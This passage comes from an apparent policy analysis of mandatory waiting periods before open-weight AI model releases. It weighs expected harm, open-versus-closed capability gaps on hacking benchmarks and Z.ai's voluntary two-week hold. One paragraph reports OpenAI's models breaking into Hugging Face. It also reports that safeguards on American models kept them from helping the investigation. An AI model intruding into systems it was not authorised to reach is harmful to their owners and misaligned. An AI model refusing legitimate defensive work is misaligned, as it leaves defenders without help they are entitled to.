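The last column shows the result if a foreign lab has already published a similar model that attackers could use to do four-fifths of the damage, with all other assumptions unchanged. Stopping Heron would then avert only a fifth as much harm, and the best wait falls from 34 days to one. Other developers' earlier releases can therefore matter more than anything the reviewers do.

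The example also shows why reviewers should need a reason to extend the wait. If they have found nothing after 30 days, the chance that Heron is dangerous has fallen from 2% to about 0.4%, and further testing is barely worth its cost. But if they have found warning signs that raise the chance to 20%, the next day of review prevents about $500 million of expected harm. A two-stage wait reserves the long delay for cases with such warning signs.

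Nobody knows the real values of p or H, and different estimates give very different answers. The calculation also assumes that a release will be stopped if the review finds a danger. Under a rule like OpenAI's, in which CAISI can only recommend changes, the review prevents harm only if the developer accepts the advice or another agency steps in.

### What the gap between open and closed models adds

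The most capable models are usually closed, and open-weight models reach the same level some months later. Estimates of this gap give a rough scale for judging a delay.

Open models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Raschka measured the gap in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. For hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in summer 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven months from a different set of tests, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

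| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Gap when the weights came out | Gap on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days | 177 days |

If Amazon had been ready to publish Ergo on 1 December and then waited 80 days without improving the model, its gap at release would have grown from 175 days to about 255. The two countries' leading open models were 84 days apart on 3 December. An American developer that matched the best Chinese model and then waited 80 days would be almost as far behind as Ergo was. A 30-day wait would put it about a third as far behind. Filing before the model is finished would reduce the added delay, since the wait could overlap with the developer's own tests.

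Delaying Ergo would probably have had little safety benefit, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher overall score and anyone could already download it. A rule that delayed every large American open model would often delay one that was weaker than a model already available. But an overall score can hide a particular danger, so the exemption should depend on tests of hacking and biology.

The gap is also the warning time defenders already have. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If defenders already have four to seven months, another 30 days adds between a seventh and a quarter to their time. The extra month helps more when an open model arrives sooner than expected. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 against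 83.8% for Fable 5, which leaves no gap. On ExploitBench, Fable 5 was still well ahead, with 78.0 against 54.4.

Delaying a release does not by itself fix vulnerable software, so during the wait the office would have to tell the people responsible for vulnerable systems what the model could do, or let vetted defenders use it. Z.ai did something similar without being legally required to. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models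 most capable of attacking software.

Delay can hurt defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models kept them from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as criminals can. Early access for vetted defenders would help with both problems, though a hospital without security staff would gain little from it, and each extra organisation with a copy makes a leak more likely.

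Z.ai's two-week wait shows that a foreign developer may accept a short delay, but Z.ai chose the length itself and could have chosen not to wait. Congress could require American hosting sites to apply the same waiting period to foreign models, but users could still download them from servers abroad. It would be more practical to let Northfield ask the office to end the wait early if a developer anywhere publishes a model at least as dangerous as Heron during the 80 days. The office should have to answer within a few days.
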